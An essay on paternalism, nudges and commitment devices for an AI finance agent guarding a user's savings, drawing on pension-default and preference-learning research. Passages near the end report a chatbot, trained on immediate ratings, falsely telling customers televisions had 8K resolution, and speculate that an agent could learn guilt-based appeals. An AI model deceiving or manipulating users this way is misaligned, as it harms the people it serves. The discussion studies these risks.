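Mara needs something firmer than the officer's charter, because she may have no reason to give except that she wants the thing. She also needs something much weaker than a psychiatric directive, because she is competent. She might write this:

1. **Scope.** This covers payments from my savings for things I want for myself. It does not cover rent, bills or medical costs that you pay directly to the landlord, supplier or clinic.
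2. **Trigger.** It applies if I order more than £200 of such payments in one day, at any hour. Go by the amount and the payee, and don't try to judge my mood.
3. **Delay.** Show me this charter and ask what has changed since I wrote it. Whatever I answer, pay 24 hours after my order unless I cancel it. If I tell you to pay sooner, refuse.
4. **Exit.** I can change or cancel this charter whenever I like, without giving a reason. The change takes effect after 24 hours. Don't stop me from paying in some other way.
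5. **Expiry.** This ends after three months unless I renew it. Before I decide, show me every payment you delayed and what I did about it.

The scope clause addresses the worry that a plan will be applied to situations its writer never imagined. It exempts the most likely urgent payments by payee, because an exemption for anything Mara calls urgent would be useless at 11.40. It will still miss some cases, such as a flight to see a sick parent, but she can pay for those with her bank card.

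Mara's trigger avoids the difficulty of the Dutch patient who couldn't say when excitement became mania. She and the agent may disagree about whether she is being rash, but both can see that £900 is over the £200 limit. However, the rule also delays sensible purchases by a day. She could apply it only at night, but a purchase that tempts her at 11.40 may tempt her just as much at breakfast.

During the delay, the agent acts as Ulysses's crew, and the objection about competence applies because the agent is overruling an adult who knows what she is doing. But this lasts only a day, and the final decision is hers, as Dworkin and Dresser would both insist. She needs no good reason to get her way. The agent asks what has changed so that she will think about it, and does not judge her answer. Because the agent pays only the next day, she also decides at 11.40 without the prospect of an immediate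 pleasure to sway her. If the seller's offer ends at midnight, she loses it, and she should know that when she signs.

The exit clause keeps her out of the Russian nobleman's position, because if she has really changed her mind about saving, she can be free within a day without convincing anybody. Cancelling the charter at 11.40 gets her the money no sooner than the order itself would, so she has little reason to do it on impulse. The same notice period applies if she wants to tighten the rules in a fit of guilt. The notice period is a crude substitute for the Dutch capacity test, but it stops her from changing the terms in a single bad evening. Because she has other ways to pay, the charter interferes only slightly with her liberty, but it is also easy to evade. If she wants a stricter block, she will have to ask her bank for one.

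The last clause addresses Schrage's frozen self and the patients' fear of being held to a plan they had forgotten to update. If Mara forgets to renew, she loses her protection, which seems a smaller harm than an old rule delaying her payments for years. She can also use the list of delayed payments to check the judgement she made in spring. If she let nine out of ten go through and is glad she did, £200 was too low.

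## Libertarian paternalism: steering people who have not asked to be bound

Most people who use a finance agent will never write a charter. They will install it, ask it to look after their savings and leave the settings alone. The company that makes the agent must still decide what it does when a customer tells it to make a £900 purchase at 11.40 at night. The agent could pay at once, list the bills due that week before paying, or wait until morning unless the customer has turned the delay off. Whichever the company picks becomes the default for everyone who has not chosen something else.

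The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of how to make such decisions. In their approach, which they called libertarian paternalism, a designer steers people towards what will probably be better for them but leaves every option open and easy to choose. Their book *Nudge* (2008) gave a popular name to the small design features that do this steering.

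### Why some default is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She can arrange it to make her customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as fat as possible. They doubt that anyone would defend the last two options. They add that putting the fruit before the desserts coerces nobody, since anyone can skip the fruit.

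This shows that the director will influence her customers whatever she does, but not that she must be a paternalist. She could put the quickest dishes first to keep the queue moving. Thaler and Sunstein also use "paternalistic" more loosely than Gerald Dworkin, whose definition requires interference with someone's liberty or autonomy. For them, an arrangement is paternalistic if somebody chose it to influence people's choices for the better. Despite its name, their conclusion is only that someone who is going to influence people anyway should consider their welfare. For a finance agent, this means that paying at once needs a justification as much as waiting does.

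The harder question is what counts as better. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure this as objectively as possible, and described inferior choices as ones people would change if they had full information, unlimited mental ability and "no lack of willpower". That is close to asking what Mara would want if she were informed and calm, which may have no definite answer. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* states the aim as making people better off "as judged by themselves". This makes Mara the judge but doesn't specify whether her judgment in the spring or at 11.40 should count.

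Sunstein compares nudges to a GPS device, which suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore. Because drivers choose their own destination, the comparison suits a customer who has told the agent to protect her savings much better than one who has told it nothing.

### Defaults, friction, reminders and required choice

Defaults work partly through inertia. Changing a setting takes time and effort, and people who procrastinate may never do it. Some people also take a default as a recommendation because they assume somebody thought about what suits most customers.

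Friction makes an option slightly more trouble to take. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, a cafeteria moves the desserts to another part of the room, so diners have to get up again after the meal to get one. This can help diners who would eat a dessert in front of them but would be glad not to have it there, although in standard economics it makes dessert-eaters worse off and benefits nobody.

Reminders and warnings leave the options as they are and draw attention to a fact, such as that a bill is due. Sunstein calls these educative nudges and distinguishes them from architectural ones such as defaults.

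A designer can also set no default and require everyone to choose. Thaler and Sunstein argue that this does not avoid the problem, because many people would rather not decide, and forcing them to is also an imposition. In pension plans, required choice produces more enrolment than leaving people to sign up, but less than enrolling them automatically.

These mechanisms address different failures. A reminder may be all Mara needs if she has forgotten her rent, but it tells her nothing new if she remembers it and wants the coat anyway. Defaults work best when people fail to act, as when they don't join a pension plan, but Mara's lapse is buying the coat. Money kept in savings by default will stay there until she tells the agent to move it.

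With friction, the aims of steering people and preserving their freedom to choose can conflict. If Mara can switch off an overnight delay on a purchase with one tap at 11.40, the delay probably won't stop her. Making her wait until the next day to switch it off may stop her, but then she can no longer buy tonight. Whether a day's wait is a small enough burden depends on what she is buying.

### Helping those who err without burdening the rest

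Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, offer a way to weigh that cost. A rule is asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. A cooling-off period for door-to-door sales is a standard example: it rescues the customer who signed in haste and barely affects the one who meant it. Camerer and colleagues hoped that this would appeal even to people who doubt that mistakes are common, since by their own account they would lose little. A rule passes the test if

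pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, I is the cost of running the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

Suppose one large late-night order in ten comes from someone like Mara in a tight month, who would lose 30 units by buying. The other nine come from people who would gain 40. Leaving out running costs and profits, blocking every such order would produce a net result of (0.1 × 30) − (0.9 × 40) = −33 units per order. An overnight delay that stopped the bad purchases and only postponed the good ones would have a net benefit if each of the other customers lost less than about 3.3 units by waiting. If half the orders came from people like Mara, the delay would have a net benefit as long as each of the others lost less than 30 units by waiting, but blocking would still produce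 a net loss, at 15 − 20 = −5 units per order.

So a mild rule can be worthwhile when a strict one would do great harm. But the designer has to know roughly how many orders are lapses. The figure of 30 units is also based on the assumption that Mara's judgement from a distance is the right one, so someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before the formula can be used to weigh the benefits of correcting it.

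### What automatic enrolment achieved

The most influential evidence on defaults comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension account into which employees pay part of their salary. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large company in health care and insurance. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or telephone to join its plan. The company then began to enrol new employees automatically unless they declined, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Employees could leave or change the rate at any time.

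Madrian and Shea compared employees with three to fifteen months' service. Of those hired in the year before the change, 37% had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. The gaps between groups also narrowed. Before the change, 43% of white employees and 22% of Black employees took part, and afterwards 88% and 81% did.

But the default also led many people to contribute at a low rate. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only 11% of participants had chosen at the same stage under the old system. The average participant's contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, partly because the new participants included people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12% of the new employees contributed 3% because it was the default and would otherwise have joined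 at a different rate. Averaged over all employees, including those who did not participate, contributions rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

These results weaken Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion that a planner who can't tell directly what is good for people should choose the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out. Few employees switched from the 3% rate, but few had picked it when they had to choose a rate themselves. An AI company that delayed payments over £200 by default might likewise find that hardly anyone changed the limit, including cautious customers who would have set it at £50 if the company had asked.

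Later research found that much of the gain disappears over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, much as the early studies did, suggested that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Following people for longer and allowing for job changes and withdrawals reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

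Part of the reason is that employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up by joining or raising their contributions later. Many employees also refused the yearly increases, which made the idea behind Save More Tomorrow the default. Across 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, compared with about 85% in earlier research. Others left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of the increases was higher in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raised the estimated effect at the firms with automatic increases by 0.4% of income, but the effect was still far below 2.6%.

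The withdrawals matter most for an agent that guards savings. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias explains both the early success of automatic saving and its later erosion. People who never get round to opting out build up a balance, then spend it when leaving a job lets them withdraw it. Mara can withdraw her savings at any time, so a default that moved money into them every payday could work well all month and still not stop her from taking it out at 11.40.

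People can also partly offset a savings default by borrowing. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) found that in Britain each month of automatic enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average employee's pension savings and £7 to unsecured debt such as overdrafts. The extra debt offsets about a fifth of the extra savings, though these employees also became slightly less likely to fail to repay their loans. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found a more favourable result among the US Army's civilian staff, whose total contributions after four years were higher by 4.1% of a year's salary because of automatic enrolment, with little sign of financial distress.

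### How well nudges work on average

Pension enrolment is an unusually strong case, because the default enrols people without their having to do anything. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges, in areas such as food, money and the environment. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. Defaults and other changes to the structure of a choice had larger effects than information or reminders.

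But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be much too high. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this in their data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same studies with a statistical correction for unpublished studies. The corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Effects varied a great deal from study to study, so some nudges may work well even if a typical one does almost nothing, and an average over cafeteria layouts, tax letters and pension forms is a poor guide to any one of them.

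DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural experiments for government. The records covered 126 trials on more than 23 million people, including the trials that failed. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in a comparable set of trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the difference to selective publication, which distorts results most when studies are small.

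The government trials mostly tested letters, emails and other messages, so their results are better evidence about reminders than about defaults. For a finance agent with a million customers, a message that changed 1.4% of decisions would be worth sending, because it costs almost nothing and annoys people only briefly. But nearly everyone who was about to lapse would still do so.

### Planners who don't know, and planners who think they do

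Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that planners cannot get the information they would need to improve people's choices. They would have to know what people really prefer, how strong each bias is, how the biases interact and what people already do to correct for them. Suppose Mara underestimates how much she will enjoy her money in old age but is also too anxious about running out of it. The two errors may roughly cancel out, and an agent that corrected only her anxiety would leave her saving too little. Or she may already keep her savings in an account that takes a day to release them, so a further delay would only irritate her.

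Thaler and Sunstein answer that the cafeteria director has to put the food somewhere, however little she knows. Her ignorance is also a reason to make opting out easy, so that people can leave a default that doesn't suit them. This argument works well for a designer who must pick some setting, but it does less to justify adding a delay that nobody requested. The option to leave also doesn't protect everyone, since many of the employees Madrian and Shea studied stayed with a default that didn't suit them.

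Planners may also be confident where they should be unsure. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this by letting participants decide which options a stranger would have. Each option combined an immediate payment with another six months later, and taking more immediately meant getting less overall. When the options were nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later, 31% of participants removed the option with €4 now and 15% removed the one with €2 now. They could have written the stranger a message or marked an option as inadvisable, so those who removed options presumably thought advice was not enough.

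Most of the people who restricted others believed they were helping. They imposed slightly more patience when both payments lay in the future than when one was available immediately. If they had been trying to protect strangers from present bias, they should have imposed less. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, whether or not temptation was behind it.

Participants took some account of the other person's wishes. They were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were content to be impatient. But when they knew little about the stranger, they tended to follow their own tastes, and the more patient they were, the more patience they required. They also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they did. As a result, patient participants imposed tougher limits than impatient ones but expected those limits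 to affect about as many people.

Brütt and Ernst (2025), in *Far from free*, repeated the exercise with 600 Americans, who each made rules for someone very like themselves and for someone very unlike them. Participants removed about a quarter of the options in both cases. Their rules depended more on what they believed the other person wanted when that person was similar to them, and more on their own tastes when the person was dissimilar. They were also somewhat less likely to think that their rules would help dissimilar people. The difference in motives appears only in an unplanned analysis that separates participants' tastes from their beliefs about others, so it needs to be replicated.

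A designer who saves carefully may set a strict overnight limit and expect few customers to notice it. The company can check this before launch by recording what customers choose without the limit and asking them later which purchases they regret. It should be especially wary of its staff's intuitions about customers much poorer, older or younger than the staff.

### Nobody asked for this

Robert Sugden objects that libertarian paternalists mistake people's complaints about themselves for requests for help. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), he argues that there is little evidence that people want to be nudged. Someone may complain about eating too much cake and still not want the café to hide it. Mara could say she is hopeless with money without wanting her bank, employer or software to do anything about it.

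Trout would reply that people who knew they couldn't resist an unreasonable risk would have consented to a correction that imposed little burden. But an AI company can usually find out whether a customer does consent, so it has less excuse than a government for relying on hypothetical consent. Sunstein's reply is better: people also choose whether to choose, and someone who finds pensions dull may be happy to let a competent employer decide. Forcing her to choose for the sake of her freedom would also be a kind of paternalism.

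Both considerations support asking each customer once, at the start, whether the agent should hold large late-night payments until morning, with "you decide for me" as a possible answer. Gym members' readiness to sign contradictory contracts is a reason not to read too much into a yes. But a yes is better evidence than silence, and asking takes the customer only a few seconds.

Other critics would prefer to make people better at deciding for themselves, which they call "boosting". Sunstein gives the example of lessons in financial literacy instead of automatic enrolment. An agent could show Mara how £900 would grow over twenty years and let her try other figures until she could estimate the growth herself. This respects her judgement, and she would keep the skill if she changed banks. But it is slow, and probably too weak to overcome a craving that will pass by morning.

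### Steering that people don't notice

Another objection is that nudges manipulate people by exploiting the same habits of thought that lead them astray. Thaler and Sunstein rightly observe that people usually don't notice the effects of familiar arrangements either, because those arrangements seem natural. But an influence that nobody noticed is different from one that somebody chose because nobody would notice it. In *Nudge* they accept a publicity condition, which bars a government from using a method it would be unwilling to defend openly.

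Telling people about a nudge may weaken it less than one might expect. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave people a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. The default still influenced people's answers when the researchers told them about it and said it might affect them. Mara's agent could announce that it holds large payments overnight unless she turns this off, and the delay might work nearly as well. Pretending to have a slow connection would fail the publicity condition, as would any tactic that depends on a false belief, because announcing it would defeat it.

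Nick Chater and George Loewenstein raise a different objection in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They argue that behavioural researchers, including themselves, have concentrated on changing individual behaviour when the rules that companies operate under needed changing. Companies that want to avoid regulation have encouraged this focus, for example by urging consumers to calculate their own carbon footprints. In experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when a green-energy default was also on offer. Similarly, an agent that makes Mara wait overnight might make it seem unnecessary to ban the false countdowns and instant credit that shops use to hurry her.

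Sunstein also supports some rules, such as compulsory seatbelts, and the case for nudges is compatible with them. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Similarly, an agent company that publishes figures showing its delay has only a modest effect is less likely to persuade people that sellers need no rules.

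### When the steering is a conversation

A cafeteria's layout is fixed and the same for every customer, whereas an AI agent can use words to steer each person differently and change its approach if the first attempt fails. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) called steering that adapts continuously to data about each person "hypernudging".

Personalized steering eases part of the knowledge problem. A company that must set one limit for a million people will get it wrong for many of them. An agent could notice that Mara returns most of what she buys after 11 p.m. while a night nurse keeps nearly everything, and suggest a delay only to Mara. It would still be guessing about Mara's reasons, but it would burden far fewer people who didn't need help.

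The same flexibility makes the publicity condition harder to apply. A company can tell customers that payments over £200 wait until morning, but it can't usefully publish every sentence its agent might say to discourage a purchase. If it trained the agent to reduce late-night spending, the agent might learn that mentioning Mara's daughter works better than mentioning her rent, even though no one at the company had decided to make her feel guilty. Mara would see only her own conversation, so she couldn't tell that the agent had tried different appeals on other customers. And if some employees took a pension setting as advice, customers will presumably give more weight to an assistant they consult all day. These are reasons for an agent to steer through fixed settings that customers can inspect, and to keep its conversation to facts they can check.

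Even then, its choice of facts may depend on how the underlying language model weighs the present against the future. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in twelve models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave each model a list of choices between a small sum soon and an equal or slightly larger sum later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question it would switch to the later payment. They used the answers to calculate a discount factor, the weight given to later money, which could range from 0.62 (most impatient) to 0.95 (most patient). They then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented.

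The largest possible gap between the two conditions was therefore 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near it. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, discounting later money more heavily when told to think about the future. Some models, such as Grok-3, gave the same answer whatever the instructions, while others' answers varied almost at random. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. No model changed its answers much when told it was a person living in Iran, Europe or the United States.

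Choosing between imaginary payments of a few cents is very different from advising someone about £900, and all twelve models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. But the two that followed the instruction both reason before they answer, as leading models now routinely do, so current models may well be easier to influence. If so, the company behind Mara's agent could make it thriftier or more indulgent with one line of hidden instructions. Leaving that line out would not make the agent neutral, because DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also tended to prefer later payments when Mazyaki and colleagues told them only to act as an AI assistant.

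## How an AI system can tell a lapse from a change of mind

Mara's order for £900 is a lapse, rather than a change of mind, if she would reverse it on reflection. Her agent can't observe whether she would, so it can only estimate the probability from the order itself, the time she gave it and her past payments.

Suppose the system has a record of 40 orders that broke Mara's savings rule. When it asked her about them later, she said she would take back 10 and stood by the other 30. She had given 6 of the 10 late at night, and 9 of the 30 she stood by. So 6 of the 15 late-night orders were lapses, and if tonight's order is like those, the probability that it is a lapse is 0.4.

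Statisticians do this calculation with Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior probability, which is the agent's estimate before it takes the hour into account. Here that is 10 in 40, or 0.25. An order is twice as likely to come late at night if it is a lapse (60% against 30%), so the agent doubles the weight of a lapse from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves the weight of a change of mind at 0.75:

probability of a lapse = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4

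These illustrative numbers show that evidence can raise the probability of a lapse and still leave a change of mind more likely. The result also depends heavily on the prior. If half of her rule-breaking orders had been lapses, the same late hour would have raised the probability of a lapse to 0.67. The 0.75 covers every order Mara would stand by, including those she gave because she had learned something new since the spring.

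Most agents will have no such record, at least to begin with.

### Inferring a bias from choices

An agent without a record can start from a theory of how people give in to temptation. Programs that learn preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose what they like best, apart from random slips. Such a program would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for systematic mistakes. It models the person as a planner whose preferences, beliefs and present bias are unknown. For each combination of these, it calculates how probable the person's actual choices would have been, and gives more weight to the combinations that make those choices more probable.

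The test case is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store on the way. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. So the program infers that she either chose very erratically or set out for the café and gave in to temptation. It also infers that she likes the café more than donuts, but not much more, since otherwise she would have walked past. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store, which suggests that she knows she might give in.

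In a third case, someone eats donuts on two trips and takes Beth's detour to the café on another. A program that ignored present bias would conclude that this person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three trips agreed. Both figures are close to even, and the survey's margin of error was 7 points. Still, the example shows why an agent shouldn't just count choices. Overspending on two nights out of three doesn't prove that Mara prefers spending.

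The detour is the most informative of the three trips, because the person went to some trouble to avoid a temptation. Mara would give her agent similar evidence if she deleted her shopping apps in March. A request for a commitment device is weaker evidence, because gym members readily signed contradictory contracts.

An apparent lapse may also have explanations other than temptation. In one experiment, Evans and colleagues told people nothing about Alice's knowledge or habits. Both people's answers and the program's calculations then favoured a false belief or an ordinary preference over temptation. Perhaps Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, or liked the further one more. People favoured temptation when they knew that she was well informed and had already seen her choose the café twice. Similarly, Mara's agent has more reason to suspect a lapse once it has checked that she knows what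 is in her account and which bills are due.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

This program works because its designers told it what kind of mistake to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without some assumption of this kind, no amount of behaviour can reveal what a person wants. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of wants, there is a planner that connects them. Mara's orders, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

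- She wants to save and sometimes gives in at night.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses wrongly.

All four predict the same orders, so watching her for longer can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce what Mara does, and the last three add almost nothing to that. The first must also specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation, to account for her giving in more often over coats than over books, for example. So the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. They prove that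 the absurd explanations add almost nothing in any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is longer. They also prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite wants and pursues them backwards.

They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has strong cards and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that his cards are even better. Calling makes sense in both cases, even though her aims are opposite.

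Assuming the right type of bias helps but may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people's discounting produces reversals like Mara's, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them. Economists can infer more by adding assumptions about which circumstances affect satisfaction. They might assume, for instance, that a change in pension rules alters what saving will be worth to Mara later but not how much she would enjoy a coat tonight. Even then, more than one pattern of discounting may fit the data, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

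The estimate of 0.4 still has some value. People judge each other's lapses all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. An agent needs such assumptions too, and somebody has to supply them. For Mara's agent, a natural one is that she usually means what she says when she sets a rule and when she looks back on a purchase. The estimate of 0.4 already relied on this assumption, because an order counted as a lapse if she later said she would take it back.

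### Evidence beyond the order itself

Given that assumption, the agent can use several kinds of evidence. Mara's stated goal makes it unlikely that she simply wants whatever she does, but an older goal is weaker evidence because she has had more time to abandon it. A reason she gives on the night may suggest that she has changed her mind, especially if the agent can check it. If she says she has had a pay rise and the account shows one, a change of mind becomes much more likely.

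Earlier reversals are probably the best evidence in Mara's payment history. Cofone observes that people with a self-control problem tend to notice that their behaviour doesn't match their aims. So if Mara has sent back most of her late-night purchases and complained about the rest, she probably has a self-control problem. Suppose such a history is three times as common before a lapse as before a change of mind. The odds of a lapse then rise from 2:3 to 6:3, a probability of 0.67. But if all those returns were of late-night purchases, they partly repeat the evidence the agent already has from the time of day, and counting both in full would make it overconfident.

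Cofone describes a test for separating temptation from uncertainty, in which researchers move both options into the future. The agent could also adapt this test by asking her whether she would place the same order if payment and delivery were both a month away. If she loses interest, she was probably drawn by the prospect of having the thing now. If she still wants it, she may have changed her mind, though someone who is excited may also misjudge what she will want in a month.

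Some systems look for motives in a person's wider behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that observes days of computer use and groups the observations in overlapping ways, because the meaning of an act can depend on what else the person does. Someone who juggles administrative chores may be overcommitted if they also keep volunteering for more, but may be procrastinating if their important work is unfinished. The system then looks for patterns among these inferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated its inferences much higher for depth than those of an earlier system (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues do not think accuracy suffered. In a trial with 12 people, an agent that used the inferences was better at addressing their underlying needs and just as useful in the moment.

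This could help Mara's agent distinguish a coat she has compared with others for three weeks from one she first saw ten minutes ago. But deep explanations are harder to check. If the agent inferred that she shops because she is lonely, it might be wrong, and neither of them could easily show that it was.

An easier approach would be to ask a language model how impulsive someone like Mara is likely to be. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that small models can do this badly. One with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, kept preferring immediate money for the same stock reason, even when the choice was between $19 now and $380 in 53 days. An 8-billion-parameter model asked to answer as a heroin user produced a story about recovery and patience, although studies find that heroin users are more impulsive than other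 people. Today's leading models are far more capable and may do better, but a plausible story about a type of person is still weak evidence about Mara.

### When more use means less benefit

A company with a million customers may prefer to judge its agent by what is easy to count, such as how often people use it and how many orders they complete. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why such figures can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. It compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

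Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. An impulsive "system 1" responds to each item at once. If the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise a thoughtful "system 2" decides whether to stay. The averages depend on four quantities:

- v is the value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
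- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item pulls the person on to the next one regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula describes the time when the person is getting something out of the feed. The second describes the time after that, when they have had enough but keep going. With v = 3 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

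| Feed | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.5, p = 0) | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish (q = 0.5, p = 0.75) | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 10 |

Both changes raise use from two items to five. One cuts the benefit from 4 to 1 and the other raises it to 10, but the company can't tell from the length of the visit which change has happened. If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, use rises to six items at p = 0.8, where the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the person stops visiting, so the company sees use rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

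The same could happen with shopping. If Mara's agent made every purchase effortless, she might order more because it found things she was glad to have, or because it removed the pauses in which she used to reconsider.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to tell which it is. The company can survey people about whether longer visits leave them happier. It can check whether longer visits coincide with fewer people coming back, which is a sign of moreishness. It can also insert a break, which gives someone who was only hooked a chance to leave, while someone who is still interested will carry on afterwards. The 24-hour delay in Mara's charter is such a break, and the agent can learn something about which orders she would have regretted from the ones she cancels during it.

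The model starts from another normative assumption, that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, so it doesn't prove that Mara's thoughtful side is right.

### Asking people after they have seen the consequences

Ratings pose a similar problem to usage because their timing matters. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people rate advice as soon as they get it, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A model can therefore earn a high rating by making people too optimistic.

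In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which the rater sees the likely consequences before giving a rating. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer can't. After the customer decides, a simulation shows whether the product met the need, and the rater then compares two conversations. The simulation need not be perfect, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by giving a false impression. Another language model played the customers and raters during training.

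Liang and colleagues then tried the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |
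| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at first. In one example, none of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the other told the truth. Both chatbots used small models that are now several generations old, so the numbers are out of date, but the incentive to please people before they know the outcome doesn't depend on a model's size.

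Mara's agent could also use hindsight to build the record behind the estimate of 0.4, by asking her a month after each purchase whether she would make it again. This is harder than the television case, where a purchase either has the feature or doesn't. Mara may get exactly the coat she expected and still be unsure whether she should have bought it. Her answer may also depend on when the agent asks. If Keinan and Kivetz are right that guilt fades and a sense of having missed out grows, ratings after a week will make too many purchases look like lapses. The agent would also have to ask about purchases she decided against, or it would never learn about the times when restraint was the mistake.

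### Models that judge someone's long-term interests

If Mara's own answers are slow to arrive, an agent might estimate what is good for her. *From Delegates to Trustees* tested language models on this task, using votes on public policy. The researchers had a model write profiles of 100 imaginary Americans. In the delegate condition, models predicted how each person would vote. In the trustee condition, they scored how well off each person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", either in each five-year period for thirty years or in the short and long term. A formula then combined the scores, giving more or less weight to the future, and picked the vote that scored higher.

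On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, giving weight to the long term mostly moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% in the delegate condition to nearly 100%. On contested questions, giving weight to the long term moved votes towards the view the model gave when researchers asked for its own. Agreement with that view rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

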